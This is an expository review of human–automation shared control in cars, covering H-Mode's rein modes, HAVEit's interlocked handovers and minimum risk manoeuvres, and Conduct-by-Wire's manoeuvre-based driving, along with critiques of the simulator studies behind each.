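A change of mode takes a moment, and the driver can see and feel its progress. If the driver loosens a tight grip, a faint arrow on the display points from Tight Rein to Loose Rein and the stick begins to vibrate slowly. A second arrow appears as the vibration speeds up, and a short burst marks the end of the change. If the driver or the automation breaks off the change, the arrows turn round and shrink away. A driver who lets go of the stick just as the certified stretch of road is ending can't feel it vibrate, so the car uses a warning sound and a visual request.

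The driver has most of the authority to change the level of automation. Except in special states for emergencies and unresponsive drivers, the automation starts a change only when its abilities no longer match the situation, and only towards less automation. If the driver asks to take over without holding the stick, the software holds the request until it detects a hand, using an interlock like HAVEit's. In an emergency, the driver can also steer, brake or accelerate hard against the automation, which returns a large share of the control to the driver.

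Baltzer and colleagues consider grip an intuitive signal because people use more force when they want more influence. That is plausible, but people also clench their hands in fright. A startled driver could squeeze the stick and be given most of the control over steering without having decided to steer. The researchers did not test this case in the study.

### From a nudge to a lane change

Baltzer and colleagues split guidance into choosing a manoeuvre and planning its trajectory (the exact path and speed), so the software plans on four levels. The manoeuvres have everyday names such as "follow lane", "follow vehicle" and "turn left", so that the units in the software match the units drivers think in.

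The software first identifies which manoeuvres are currently possible. It then rates the positive and negative aspects of each, combines both ratings into a single score, which the designers call a valential, and suggests the manoeuvre with the highest score. If a lorry is blocking the right-hand lane and the left-hand lane is clear, the car can stay behind or overtake, and overtaking may score higher because it saves time. If a fast car is approaching from behind on the left, overtaking is ruled out or scores badly. Designers make a value judgement when they set the weights, because they are deciding in advance how to weigh a minute saved against a little extra risk.

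In Loose Rein, the driver gives an order by starting an ordinary driving movement, such as pushing the stick to the left. The software matches this gesture to the best-fitting manoeuvre, such as "change to left lane". A head-up display then shows the planned path as if it lay on the road ahead, and the car steers along it. Seeing the path lets the driver react if the software has misread the gesture. This could easily happen, since drivers also move the stick sideways to adjust the car's position slightly within its lane.

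A module called the coupling valve combines the two sets of commands into one command for the car. The name likens distributing control to regulating pressure with a valve in a hydraulic system. In Tight Rein the valve lets through only a small contribution from the automation. Baltzer and colleagues give 30% of the necessary steering angle as an example, so in a bend that needs 10 degrees the automation would supply 3 and the driver 7. In Loose Rein the proportions are nearly reversed. In Secured Rein the driver has no physical connection to the steering and receives information only by sight and sound.

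Take the drive to Frankfurt again, with the lorry doing 80 km/h in the right-hand lane near Limburg.

In Tight Rein, the driver decides to overtake, checks the left-hand lane and steers across with the stick. The automation adds a light force, which probably pulls towards the old lane until the car is well across the line, because the software mostly interprets the driver's inputs in this mode as following the lane or the vehicle ahead. The driver then accelerates past the lorry and steers back.

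In Loose Rein, the car settles behind the lorry by itself. The software may rate the left-hand lane as the better option and suggest it, but the driver decides. When the driver nudges the stick to the left, a blue path into that lane appears and the car follows it. Pushing the stick forwards raises the speed, and a nudge to the right brings the car back in front of the lorry.

In Secured Rein, the driver may be reading. The software selects the overtaking manoeuvre because it has the highest score and, if its information is good enough, starts the lane change without requesting approval. The path on the head-up display is now dark violet. The driver can still adjust the target speed on the touchscreen, but to reject the manoeuvre and stay behind the lorry, the driver must take hold of the stick, which moves the car into Loose Rein and so changes the whole division of control.

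The same push to the left steers the car in Tight Rein and orders a complete lane change in Loose Rein. A driver who mistakes Tight Rein for Loose Rein could nudge the stick, wait for the car to finish the lane change and end up straddling the line. A driver who makes the opposite mistake could trigger a lane change with a small correction. H-Mode therefore depends heavily on mode awareness, although its controls feel continuous.

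### From a tick to full automatic control

In very critical situations the automation gradually disconnects the driver, for instance when the car is closing fast on an obstacle in Tight Rein and the driver does nothing. The stick first gives two short pulses (a "double tick"), then vibrates and pushes away from the obstacle with increasing force. Finally the driver's input no longer has any effect, and the automation brakes or swerves.

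A similar sequence protects the edge of the road. The designers call it a virtual gravel trap, after the beds of gravel that slow cars leaving a racetrack. If the driver steers back towards the software's target path, the connection is fully restored step by step. In an earlier version described by Schieben and colleagues, the guiding forces were weaker in Tight Rein than in Loose Rein, but the vibration was the same in both because the danger is the same whoever is steering.

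The timing is a compromise, because drivers learn to ignore warnings that often come too early, while a late warning may not prevent the crash. *Haptisch-multimodale Interaktion für hochautomatisierte, kooperative Fahrzeugführung bei Fahrstreifenwechsel-, Brems- und Ausweichmanövern* (Heesen, Kelsch and colleagues, 2010) based the steps on time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. A car doing 130 km/h closes on the lorry at about 14 metres per second, so at a gap of 100 metres the time to collision is about seven seconds.

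The first threshold is roughly where drivers, on average, decide to change lane. The second leaves enough time for a distracted driver to react, and the third enough for an attentive one. The last leaves only just enough time for an automatic manoeuvre.

This version uses an active steering wheel and pedals instead of a stick. In Tight Rein, nothing happens at the first threshold, because the driver is already driving. At the second threshold, the accelerator pedal begins to push back, and at the third it gives a double tick and then vibrates more and more strongly. At the last threshold, the car brakes fully, or swerves if it is too late to brake and there is room.

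In Loose Rein the sequence starts earlier, to bring a less active driver back into the task. At the first threshold, a double tick on the steering wheel suggests a lane change without moving the car. The pedal starts to push back a second earlier than in Tight Rein, and the car brakes partially at the third threshold. The driver can take over at any time until the emergency manoeuvre, during which the prototype disconnected the driver.

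Six people aged 23 to 50 tried it in a fixed simulator. The researchers first explained the horse metaphor and asked what such a car should do. Each participant then acted out the automation's behaviour on the controls, while a designer felt the movements through a second, linked set. Five of the six expected a car in Loose Rein to change lane by itself quite early in the approach. The designers had given that decision to the driver, so the metaphor did not lead participants to expect the intended division of authority. It did give them a fairly definite picture, since their expectations of a horse-like car varied less than their expectations of an "electronic co-pilot". They also thought the horse-like car more likely to feel its driver and to let the driver feel its intentions.

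The participants then drove while doing a visual task, without having had the signals explained. They rated the system as useful and easy to follow, but most did not consciously notice the pedal pushing back at the middle stage. The force may have increased too gradually, or their feet may have adapted to it. Only three of the six noticed the double tick on the steering wheel early in the approach, though everyone recognised the pedal's double tick and vibration later on. At least in this version, participants noticed the abrupt signals more often than the gradual one, which fits poorly with the idea that a driver can follow the automation's intentions through a steady flow of forces.

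After training, the participants rated their control in critical situations slightly lower than before. Heesen and colleagues suspect that many had at first believed they carried out the emergency manoeuvres themselves, and learned only later that the automation had briefly taken control. If so, drivers can mistake the automation's actions for their own, which makes their accounts poor evidence of who was in control.

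### Ten drivers and a failure in a curve

DLR ran an early test of whether Loose Rein keeps drivers ready to take over. In *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008) had five men and five women, aged 18 to 59, drive with an active sidestick in a moving-base simulator. The route was 3.5 kilometres of winding two-way road with a 50 km/h limit.

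Each participant drove manually, in Tight Rein, in Loose Rein and with full automation. In Loose Rein, which differed from the later prototype's mode of the same name, the stick guided the car with strong forces, but drivers still had to add a little force in curves and to accelerate. With full automation they could take their hands off the stick.

On some runs the drivers also had a search task on a screen to their lower right. They had to find a place name among 19 others on a map and read out the number beside it, according to Schieben and colleagues, whose paper appears to be an interim report on the same study after eight drivers. Drivers solved an average of 6.6 tasks in manual driving and 35.2 with full automation. The car drove more slowly under full automation because its controller was cautious, which probably gave drivers some extra time, but not enough to explain a fivefold rise.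 The car also kept its lane more precisely as the level of automation increased.

In the interim results, average mental demand with the search task, measured on a standard workload questionnaire, was 14.4 in manual driving, 14.3 in Tight Rein and 9.3 in Loose Rein. Overall effort was 13.7, 12.2 and 9.7 respectively. Tight Rein thus reduced effort a little but left mental demand almost unchanged. On a ten-step scale where higher values meant more control by the car, drivers placed Tight Rein at 4.1 and Loose Rein at 6.6, so they perceived the division of control roughly as the designers intended. In the full group, frustration was highest in Loose Rein because one participant had particular trouble with the automation's authority.

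At the end of the last run, the automation failed in a curve and a warning sounded. The five participants using full automation all left the road, while the five driving in Loose Rein all took over in time and stayed on the road, although some briefly crossed into the opposite lane, where the simulation had no oncoming traffic.

Flemisch and colleagues called the data preliminary, said that they still needed statistical analysis and advised using them with caution. Even so, the difference between the groups is too large to dismiss. If five of the ten drivers had been bound to leave the road in either mode, only one of the 252 ways of dividing the drivers into two groups of five would have put all five in the fully automated group. But five recoveries out of five are too few to show how often Loose Rein drivers would recover in general, and would not be surprising even if the true rate were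 only about 60%.

The cause is also uncertain. The Loose Rein drivers had a hand on the stick, were already helping to steer through the curve and had probably been watching the road more, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these advantages. De Winter's complaint about failures staged at the worst possible moment also applies, since the result might have been different if the car had signalled the driver to take over ten seconds before the curve.

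Drivers' behaviour in Loose Rein may matter as much as the mode itself. In the interim report, participants expected Tight Rein to allow only brief distractions, as in ordinary driving. In Loose Rein they thought they could telephone, operate the navigation system or work on a laptop. Someone typing on a laptop has no hand on the stick and so loses the contact that the argument for Loose Rein depends on.

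### Twenty drivers and the comfort of Loose Rein

Baltzer and colleagues tested the later prototype, with its three modes and grip-sensitive stick, on ten women and ten men aged 19 to 34. The participants drove on a simulated three-lane motorway with other traffic. Each session lasted two hours and included a questionnaire, a part in which they helped shape the design, and two rounds of evaluation with ten minutes of training in between.

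The clearest result, which the researchers had not expected, was that participants felt most comfortable with the division of control in Loose Rein. They gave it an average of 6.1 out of 7. Their spoken comments suggested that they felt safer than in Tight Rein and enjoyed having more to do than in Secured Rein. *Beyond Task Performance* (2025), a study of people working with a robot, also found a preference for an intermediate division of control.

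*Beyond Task Performance* found that performance on the joint task was best at the highest level of automation, but people felt most absorbed and most in control of their actions at the two intermediate levels.

The results for mode awareness were less convincing. When asked whether they generally knew which mode they were in, participants gave an average rating of 5.35 out of 7. The standard deviation was 1.93, so some must have rated themselves below the midpoint of the scale. The question also measures confidence more than knowledge, because a driver who has mistaken Loose Rein for Tight Rein is unaware of the mistake. A stricter test would be to stop the simulation at random moments, ask participants for the current mode and compare their answers with the software's record.

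Twenty people are enough to reveal confusing displays and awkward controls, and to give a fairly stable comfort rating for drivers like these, but too few to show how often a rare mistake happens. If one driver in 50 misread the mode dangerously, a sample of 20 would probably contain no such driver. A two-hour session with people in their twenties and early thirties also cannot show how older drivers would manage the grip thresholds, or what anyone would do after a year of uneventful trips. The study did not compare H-Mode with a conventional car, so it supports the claim that H-Mode is usable but not that it is safer. Baltzer and colleagues asked for further experiments on how quickly the modes should change and how the car should disconnect the driver when it approaches another vehicle.

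### Later work

Engineers have also applied the horse metaphor to aircraft and uncrewed helicopters, and later researchers derived steering gestures from it. Some cars on the market offer a simpler form of shared steering that does not use the metaphor. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) note in *Design intent gets lost in translation* that Ford's and Nissan's lane centring stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, whereas Tesla's and General Motors' did not at the time of their study.

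DLR is still working on the underlying problem under another name. Its *From automation to collaboration* (2026) announced AutHUMate, a European project that aims to adapt the interaction between driver and automation by combining driver monitoring, sensing of the driving context and interfaces that use several senses. The project's test facilities include a simulator for truck drivers. In 2003, the NASA group had similarly suggested that a vehicle might sense how engaged its operator was and adjust its behaviour to match.

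## HAVEit: handing control back and forth without dropping it

Some of the engineers behind H-Mode also worked on HAVEit (Highly Automated Vehicles for Intelligent Transport), an EU research project that ran from 2008 to 2011. The project put the idea of a movable division of control into test cars, trucks and a bus. The supplier Continental led the consortium of 17 partners, which had a budget of €28 million (Schieben, 2012, *The HAVEit project*). According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, one aim was to produce results that industry could use within three to five years, which may explain why HAVEit kept the steering wheel and pedals.

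The project showed seven vehicles at Borås, Sweden, in June 2011. According to eeNews Europe's *HAVEit project proves series maturity of automatic driving*, one system steered a car through motorway roadworks, another overtook at the push of a button, and a third slowed a truck as it approached a traffic jam.

### Three modes

The driver of DLR's test car, FASCar II, chose between three modes with a button (DLR, 2011). In the *driver assisted* mode, the driver drove, and the steering wheel moved slightly as a warning if the car was about to leave its lane. In the *semi-automated* mode, adaptive cruise control kept the speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead while the driver steered. In the *highly automated* mode, the car also kept itself in lane and the driver could let go of the wheel.

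*Towards Highly Automated Driving* (Flemisch, Nashashibi and colleagues, 2010) defines HAVEit's "highly automated" driving as driving in which the car could technically manage alone but uses that capability in a way that keeps the driver meaningfully involved. Drivers of FASCar II had to stay attentive even with their hands in their lap, and they remained responsible throughout. This is closer to hands-off Level 2 than to Level 3 on the SAE scale, which appeared later, in 2014, although the car could also bring itself to a safe stop.

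### Who could change the mode

The driver could switch freely between the available modes, but the automation could normally only propose a mode change. If a sensor degraded, the highly automated mode became unavailable and the other two remained.

There were four exceptions. The automation could start a transition towards the driver when it could no longer handle the surroundings, or when it detected that the driver was drowsy or distracted. It could take more control when an emergency required braking and the driver had too little time to react, or when the driver had ignored a takeover request despite escalating alarms.

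HAVEit's designers had the car prompt a drowsy driver to take on more of the driving, which seems perverse and fits badly with the principle that authority should not exceed ability. They did so because the driver was responsible for supervising the car, and a car that carried on in highly automated mode with its driver half asleep would have had no supervisor. The prompt was also partly a test of whether the driver could still respond, and the car stopped if the driver could not.

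The test depends on detecting drowsiness. HAVEit combined a camera that tracked the driver's eyes and gaze with indirect clues such as steering activity and how much the car wandered in its lane. Drowsy drivers wander more, but in highly automated mode the car does the lane keeping, so most of the indirect clues disappear just when drowsiness is most likely. The system then has to rely mainly on the camera.

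### The interlock

HAVEit's engineers called their safeguard against a control deficit an *interlocked transition*. In this transition, which Schieben also calls a "handshake", neither the driver nor the automation gives up control until the other has confirmed taking it. The automation hands control back to the driver in the following sequence.

1. The automation asks the driver to take over, with sounds and a message on the display, and keeps driving.
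2. It looks for evidence that the driver has responded. The driver may have put their hands on the wheel, applied force to the wheel or a pedal, or pressed the button for a lower mode. An attention monitor provides a further check.
3. Once the evidence is clear, the automation withdraws to the share of control that belongs to the new mode.
4. If no evidence comes, it carries out a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which brings the car to a safe stop and holds it there until the driver takes over.

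The same principle applies when the driver hands control to the automation. Pressing the button for the highly automated mode only requests the change, so the driver must keep steering until the display confirms it.

The fourth step works only if the car can always stop, and the HAVEit software continuously planned for this. One of its planning methods considered eleven manoeuvres. Nine combined a choice of speed (faster, slower or the same) with a choice of lane (left, right or the same). The other two were stopping in the rightmost lane and braking as hard as possible. Flemisch and colleagues explain that every planned path also had to end in a stop within the area covered by the sensors, because a traffic jam might begin just beyond it.

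### A takeover request on the A3

Suppose the car is driving itself to Frankfurt at 130 km/h when its software detects that it cannot handle the roadworks ahead. The table lists the steps HAVEit takes if the driver does not respond. The times come from UN Regulation No. 157, a later international rule for automated lane keeping systems, as described in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024).

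| Time since request | Distance travelled | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | Sounds an alarm, displays the request and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | 144 m | Makes the warning more urgent |
| 10 s at the earliest | 361 m | Starts the minimum risk manoeuvre, braking at up to 4 m/s² |
| About 19 s | 524 m | Stands still and waits for the driver |

If a driver takes five seconds to put down a magazine, look up and take hold of the wheel, the car travels about 180 metres in that time. The automation then withdraws and the driver steers the car into the roadworks. If the driver grips the wheel but keeps looking at a phone, the hands-on check still passes, so the attention monitor has to detect the distraction.

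A car that stops on a motorway is a hazard to everyone behind it. The regulation allows the car to change lanes first if that is less risky than stopping where it is. Karakaya points out that the usual term today is "minimal risk manoeuvre", not "minimum risk manoeuvre". Nobody can work out the lowest possible risk beforehand, because it depends on what other drivers do.

### Testing the transitions

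The first experiment on HAVEit's transitions took place in a driving simulator in Würzburg. Eight people drove by hand and eight in highly automated mode along a two-lane motorway for 50 minutes, mostly behind another vehicle. The automated group occasionally had to take over when the system could not manage a situation.

The drivers coped well on the whole. They responded especially quickly when they knew the system's limits and could see one coming, and afterwards they drove about as well as the manual group. But when something happened suddenly that the system had not detected, they reacted later than the manual drivers. An interlock doesn't help in this case, because it only protects a handover that the driver or the automation has started, and neither starts one if the automation has missed the obstacle and the driver trusts the automation.

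The drivers found the system comfortable and easy to understand, but some doubted its usefulness. They complained that if they still had to pay attention, they would rather drive than watch for the moment to step in. Flemisch and colleagues concluded that this version was either too automated, leaving the driver too little to do, or not robust enough, demanding too much attention. They reported promising results from a newer version that changed both. Drivers also considered the sounds more necessary than the display, which some had not noticed.

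*How to interact with a highly automated vehicle* (Schieben, Temme and colleagues, 2011) reports a usability test in which eight people tried an early prototype in a fixed simulator. Participants found ordinary transitions easy to understand and handle, but had trouble with one of the switching devices. All eight noticed when the car rejected a transition, the case most likely to produce a control deficit, and dealt with it safely. Takeover requests went less smoothly because the interaction design was too conservative. Any interlock involves this trade-off, because the more proof it requires before releasing control, the longer a driver who is already steering may have to work against the automation.

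Drivers can also start a transition without meaning to. In ordinary adaptive cruise control, pressing the accelerator usually speeds the car up for a moment and leaves the system on. In highly automated mode, designers must decide whether the same press should also return the steering to the driver. *What happens when I push the accelerator pedal?* (Schieben, Flemisch and colleagues, 2011) compared four HAVEit prototypes in a simulator. Participants based their expectations on what the same prototype had done in its less automated modes. After a 15-minute drive, most understood the transitions, even where the car had surprised them at first, although some designs were harder to grasp.

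This is a good argument for making a pedal behave the same way in every mode. It is weaker evidence that drivers would respond correctly in an emergency, because the researchers asked them what they understood straight after the drive. A driver who presses the accelerator in fright a year later may well fall back on habits from driving an ordinary car.

The engineers first ran a rudimentary version of the system in a real vehicle, a DLR test car, with simulated obstacles and precise satellite positioning. *EU-project HAVEit Deliverable D41.3* (Temme, Hesse and colleagues, 2010) documents the vehicle tests. The project then applied its general transition rules to demonstration vehicles from manufacturers including Volkswagen and Volvo.

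### What later takeover studies add

Karakaya cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 takeover studies, in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, with times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The average is reassuringly well below ten seconds, but a car must also allow for slow drivers.

More recent evidence casts doubt on how much a hand on the wheel proves about a driver's readiness. For the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), researchers tested 97 people in simulators at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. Participants read, ate, drank, solved puzzles or used a phone while the car drove itself for two to four minutes. With nothing else to do, they took over in a little over three seconds on average. When playing a game on a handheld phone, they took 4.6 seconds at UCL and 5.3 at Loughborough. Some people took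 more than ten seconds, and participants rarely checked their mirrors after the request to take over.

The two sites registered a takeover differently. At UCL, any input to the wheel or pedals counted, much like the physical signs in HAVEit's interlock. At Loughborough, participants had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control. Only 12% of the UCL participants had fully put the phone game away when they took over, compared with 83% at Loughborough. For people watching a film on a mounted phone, the figures were 16% and 44%. The simulators also differed and the Loughborough group was much smaller, so the spoken confirmation may not explain the gap. But given its size, it could be worth testing whether drivers should also declare themselves ready, as pilots do, in addition to giving the physical signs.

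In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues studied eight Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners, on real roads. The assessors sat in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road, while a hidden professional driver acted as the automation in traffic jams. Although they were allowed to look away from the road, they generally kept monitoring it and stayed physically ready to take over. They also wanted to know why the car was asking them to take over. This was much how the HAVEit project had expected its drivers to behave. But the assessors were experts on a short trip and knew that a person was driving, so ordinary owners may behave quite differently after months of use.

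The 2026 paper also cites an on-road study in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds after a takeover before they watched the road ahead as much as in normal manual driving. An interlock can confirm within a few seconds that someone is steering, well before that person is fully aware of the surrounding traffic.

### The right to override in an emergency

Drivers could override HAVEit even during an emergency manoeuvre that they had been too slow to make themselves. The law required this, and it also made practical sense because sensors make mistakes. A driver who sees a clear road ahead should be able to cancel needless braking before the car behind hits them. DLR also linked the driver's responsibility to the power to override the system "at any time and in any situation". Without that power, it would have been hard to justify holding the driver responsible.

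As with H-Mode's grip sensors, the danger is that the software will classify a startled reaction as a deliberate override. If the automation withdraws because a frightened driver has wrenched the wheel or stamped on the accelerator, it leaves that driver in control when they cannot cope.

UN Regulation No. 157 partly separates the two. A driver can end the minimum risk manoeuvre by steering with enough force for long enough, so a brief jerk of the wheel does not count. A driver can also end it by holding the wheel while either braking or accelerating, or while the system detects that the driver is attentive. But the system may block any input that it detects is about to cause a collision, so the driver's right to override is no longer absolute.

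Drivers also override the automation because they want a different manoeuvre from the one the car is carrying out. Karakaya found this to be the main reason for intervening across four studies. Under some conditions, giving drivers information about traffic in the neighbouring lanes to help them decide reduced the risk of a collision.

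## Conduct-by-Wire: ordering manoeuvres instead of steering

In Conduct-by-Wire, the driver's main task is to choose manoeuvres. When the driver orders a change to the left lane, for example, the car steers, accelerates and brakes to carry it out. Engineers and ergonomists at the Technical University of Darmstadt developed the concept and tested it mainly in simulators.

### Moving the driver's input up a level

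The idea was a response to the growing number of assistance systems, each with its own controls and displays. *Entwicklung und Evaluation eines Interaktionskonzepts zur manöverbasierten Führung von Fahrzeugen* (Franz, 2014) gives an example of a problem this can cause. A driver using adaptive cruise control in the right-hand lane of a motorway starts to move left. The car ahead brakes hard while another car is in the left blind spot. The driver has to respond to two separate systems at once and work out what their warnings mean together.

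Winner and Hakuli (2006), in *Conduct-by-wire*, proposed merging assistance systems into one, which the driver would command at the guidance level. They called this the "conducting level", hence the name. The car converts each order into a desired movement, and electronic steering, brakes and drive carry it out. Since only one set of commands reaches these components, engineers no longer have to coordinate several systems with each other and with the driver's own steering and braking.

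Winner and Hakuli left responsibility for driving with the driver. Conduct-by-Wire would probably count as Level 2 in the later SAE scheme, because the driver still has to supervise. According to TU Darmstadt's *Conduct-by-Wire 2*, the first research project ran from April 2008 to April 2010 and covered motorways. A second project extended the concept to rural roads and towns.

### Who does what

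To divide the work, the Darmstadt group used Holger Luczak's simple 1975 model of how people process information. For example, a driver detects a red light, recognises it as the brake light of the car ahead, decides to brake and presses the pedal. The group assigned each of these four steps using lists that compare the strengths of humans and machines. Such lists date back to the 1950s and are called MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

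| Step | Human strengths | Machine strengths | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensitive eyes and ears | Sensors such as radar, which pick up what people cannot | Both |
| Recognise | Identifying patterns in sights and sounds | Short reaction time | Both |
| Decide | Coping with incomplete information and surprises | Applying fixed rules quickly and reliably | Car if a rule settles the matter, otherwise driver |
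| Act | None listed | Doing several complex things precisely at once | Car, while the driver monitors |

Franz reports the main criticisms of these lists, made by Sidney Dekker and David Woods in 2002. The lists assume that people think in sequential steps, and that the strengths of humans and machines are fixed and independent of each other. But automating a task can create new tasks for the human. In the last row of the table, for example, the car acts, so the driver has to watch it for mistakes, the kind of task Bainbridge had warned about. Franz accepts the criticism and treats the division as a starting point that the designers could depart from.

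The lists also provide little reason for the driver to choose the manoeuvre. Software may become better than people at judging whether a gap is safe, and under the lists it would then make that decision. But even with better sensors, whether to overtake a lorry or stay behind it for the next ten kilometres would still be partly a matter of taste.

### The manoeuvre catalogue

Drivers can only order manoeuvres that both they and the software know. But Jatzkowski et al. point out in *Zum Fahrmanoeverbegriff im Kontext automatisierter* that researchers have no uniform definition of a driving manoeuvre and no agreed set of them. The Darmstadt group therefore asked drivers to watch films of traffic recorded from a driver's point of view and name the decisions that driver was making.

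They named some manoeuvres explicitly, such as turning left. They also expected the car to follow the road, brake and set off again by itself once it had finished an ordered manoeuvre. The catalogue calls this an implicit manoeuvre, because it needs no order. Three parameters let the driver adjust how the car drives.

| Entry | Type | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the road, including braking, stopping and setting off | Implicit manoeuvre | None |
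| Straight on | Explicit manoeuvre | None |
| Change lane | Explicit manoeuvre | Left or right |
| Turn | Explicit manoeuvre | Left or right |
| Desired speed | Parameter | Chosen by the driver |
| Time gap to the vehicle ahead | Parameter | 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds |
| Offset from the middle of the lane | Parameter | None, or 10% or 20% of the lane width to either side |

At 130 km/h, the time gaps correspond to distances of about 36 to 90 metres. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, the largest offset is 70 centimetres. Overtaking is not a separate command, so a driver who wants to pass the lorry near Limburg orders a change to the left lane and, once past, a change back to the right.

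Asking drivers to name the decisions in a film should produce commands that are easy to understand. But they will probably leave out the many small adjustments that have no common name.

The engineers also approached the catalogue from the car's side, where software translates each order into a pair of driving functions, one for steering and one for speed. In *Development and Validation of Manoeuvre-based Driver Assistance Functions for Conduct-by-wire*, Hakuli, Kluin and colleagues (2010) started with a provisional list of these functions and looked for simulated journeys the car could not complete with them. Each failure showed that a function was either missing or badly implemented.

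The car also needs a rule for when the driver gives no order. For instance, the car cannot stop at the fork where a motorway splits in two. It stays on the priority road if it is on one, and otherwise goes straight on. If no path leads straight on, it stops in town, but takes the rightmost path on a rural road or motorway. A driver who forgets to give an order may therefore end up on the wrong motorway, but the car will still be driving safely.

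### When the car cannot carry out an order

The car works out which manoeuvres the road and the traffic rules allow. The first interface was a touchscreen that greyed out the buttons for unavailable manoeuvres.

Other traffic may also block a manoeuvre that the driver has already ordered. Suppose the driver behind the lorry orders a change to the left lane while a column of cars is passing. The car stays behind the lorry and keeps checking the path for up to ten seconds. If a gap opens after six seconds, the car changes lane without needing a new order. If none opens in time, it drops the order and continues in its lane.

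Michael Schreiber, who wrote an earlier dissertation on the project, chose the ten seconds because he assumed that drivers can usually keep track of the situation and remember their order for that long. This seems reasonable, but at 80 km/h the car covers 222 metres in that time. A driver who has meanwhile seen the sign for their exit and decided not to overtake may be surprised when the car pulls out.

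Drivers can switch the whole system off at any time by braking or steering, and then drive as in an ordinary car. This rule is easy to remember and lets them override the automation quickly. But as Franz describes it, a driver who taps the brake only to slow down also gets the steering back. If that driver's hands are in their lap, nobody is steering. HAVEit's interlock was meant to prevent this kind of control deficit.

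Franz left transitions out of the dissertation's experiments, so the results cannot show how often drivers would make this mistake. Pfromm (2016), in *Menschbezogener Umgang mit Systemstörungen bei teilautomatisierter manöverbasierter Fahrzeugführung*, later studied the related problem of system faults in manoeuvre-based driving.

### Gates at intersections

At an intersection, the car's path crosses those of other road users, so someone has to judge when it is safe to continue, as well as choose the manoeuvre. Early work on Conduct-by-Wire assumed that the car would make this judgement alone. Geyer (2013), in *Entwicklung und Evaluierung eines kooperativen Interaktionskonzepts an Entscheidungspunkten*, examined how driver and car could make it together.

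Geyer divides the manoeuvre at decision points called *gates*. A gate lies just before a stretch of road where the car could collide with someone, at the last point where it can wait safely. Each gate has a list of what the driver or car must check before passing it, such as traffic from the right and free space ahead.

Geyer designed three versions with increasing help from the car. In the *display* version, the car shows the next gate and the driver decides whether to continue. In the *suggestion* version, the car also recommends continuing or stopping, and the driver confirms or rejects the recommendation. In the *decision* version, the car continues by itself if it classifies the way as clear. If it classifies the way as blocked, it suggests stopping and does so unless the driver orders otherwise.

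The decision version treats the two cases differently because software can detect an obstacle that isn't there or miss a real one, and measures against one error tend to make the other more likely. Geyer argues that people are better than software at judging whether a detected obstacle is real, so the driver has the final say when the software would stop the car.

This is a sensible way to deal with phantom obstacles, but missing a real one is more dangerous. If the sensors fail to detect an oncoming motorcycle, the car drives on and only informs the driver, who has to notice the mistake and intervene in time.

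If neither the driver nor the car decides, the gate stays closed. The car suspends the manoeuvre, keeps steering along the planned path and brakes to a standstill at the gate. It resumes the manoeuvre as soon as the driver or the car opens the gate. In all three versions, the car also makes an emergency stop as a last resort if a collision is imminent.

Geyer applied the scheme to 400 traffic scenarios based on German traffic law and road-design guidelines. The number and position of the gates were always clear, assuming everyone obeyed the rules. However, the same order did not always lead to the same gates. For example, a left turn can require two gates at one intersection and one at another, depending on who has priority and which roads lead into it. The car therefore has to recognise the type of intersection reliably, and drivers may find it harder to predict where it will stop.

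### A left turn across oncoming traffic

For example, a car with the suggestion version might approach a crossroads at 30 km/h. There are no priority signs, so under German law traffic from the right goes first. The driver orders a left turn, which has two gates here.

The first gate is at the entrance to the intersection. Before passing it, the driver and the car have to check for traffic from the right and for free space up to the second gate. Geyer takes braking at 2.5 to 4 m/s² as comfortable for drivers. At 3 m/s², the car would have to start braking about 12 metres before the gate if the gate were still closed. Here nobody is coming from the right, so the car suggests continuing, the driver confirms, and the car drives on to the middle of the intersection.

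At the second gate, the car has to let oncoming traffic pass. It considers the turn safe if

d / v ≥ t_turn + t_detect

Here d is the distance between the oncoming car and the area the turning car needs to keep clear, and v is the oncoming car's speed. The two times on the right are how long the turn takes and how long the sensors need to detect other road users.

Suppose the turn takes 4 seconds and detection takes 0.5 seconds. An oncoming car 35 metres away at 30 km/h will arrive in 4.2 seconds, which is less than the required 4.5, so the automation suggests waiting. The next oncoming car is 50 metres away and will arrive in 6 seconds, so the automation now suggests continuing. The driver confirms, and the car completes the turn and goes back to following the road.

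A driver could easily disagree with the car's suggestion about the first gap. Geyer cites observations of real traffic in which the average gap to oncoming vehicles in left turns was 3.8 seconds. Many drivers might therefore reject the suggestion and turn in front of the first car, which this version allows. Geyer argues that Conduct-by-Wire, unlike H-Mode, needs no arbitration because the driver orders and the car executes. That holds for choosing the manoeuvre, but a disagreement at a gate may still need arbitration.

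Geyer tested the three versions with 42 people in a fixed-base simulator at urban intersections. The versions differed significantly in how safely participants got through the intersections, how long they took to decide, and how quickly they reacted when the automation behaved inappropriately. Participants rated the concept positively overall, but their ratings tended to fall as the car made more of the decisions.

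### Schreiber's motorway test

Schreiber's earlier evaluation of the first interface tested whether people can drive by ordering manoeuvres at all. The interface's 8.4-inch touchscreen sat in the middle of the steering wheel and did not turn with it. Drivers pressed symbols to order manoeuvres and set their desired speed on a bar, and the screen could vibrate to acknowledge their input. A head-up display showed the current manoeuvre and speed.

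According to Franz, 41 people, 32 of them men, drove a simulated 120-kilometre stretch of motorway from Darmstadt to Helmstadt. Their average age was 28. Each drove the route once with Conduct-by-Wire and once with ordinary controls.

Participants changed lane 2,636 times with Conduct-by-Wire and 3,068 times with ordinary controls, an average of 64 lane changes per driver instead of 75. The 14% drop was statistically significant. Pressing a button may have taken more effort than turning the wheel, or drivers may have been more content to stay behind a slower vehicle when they didn't have to steer, but the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

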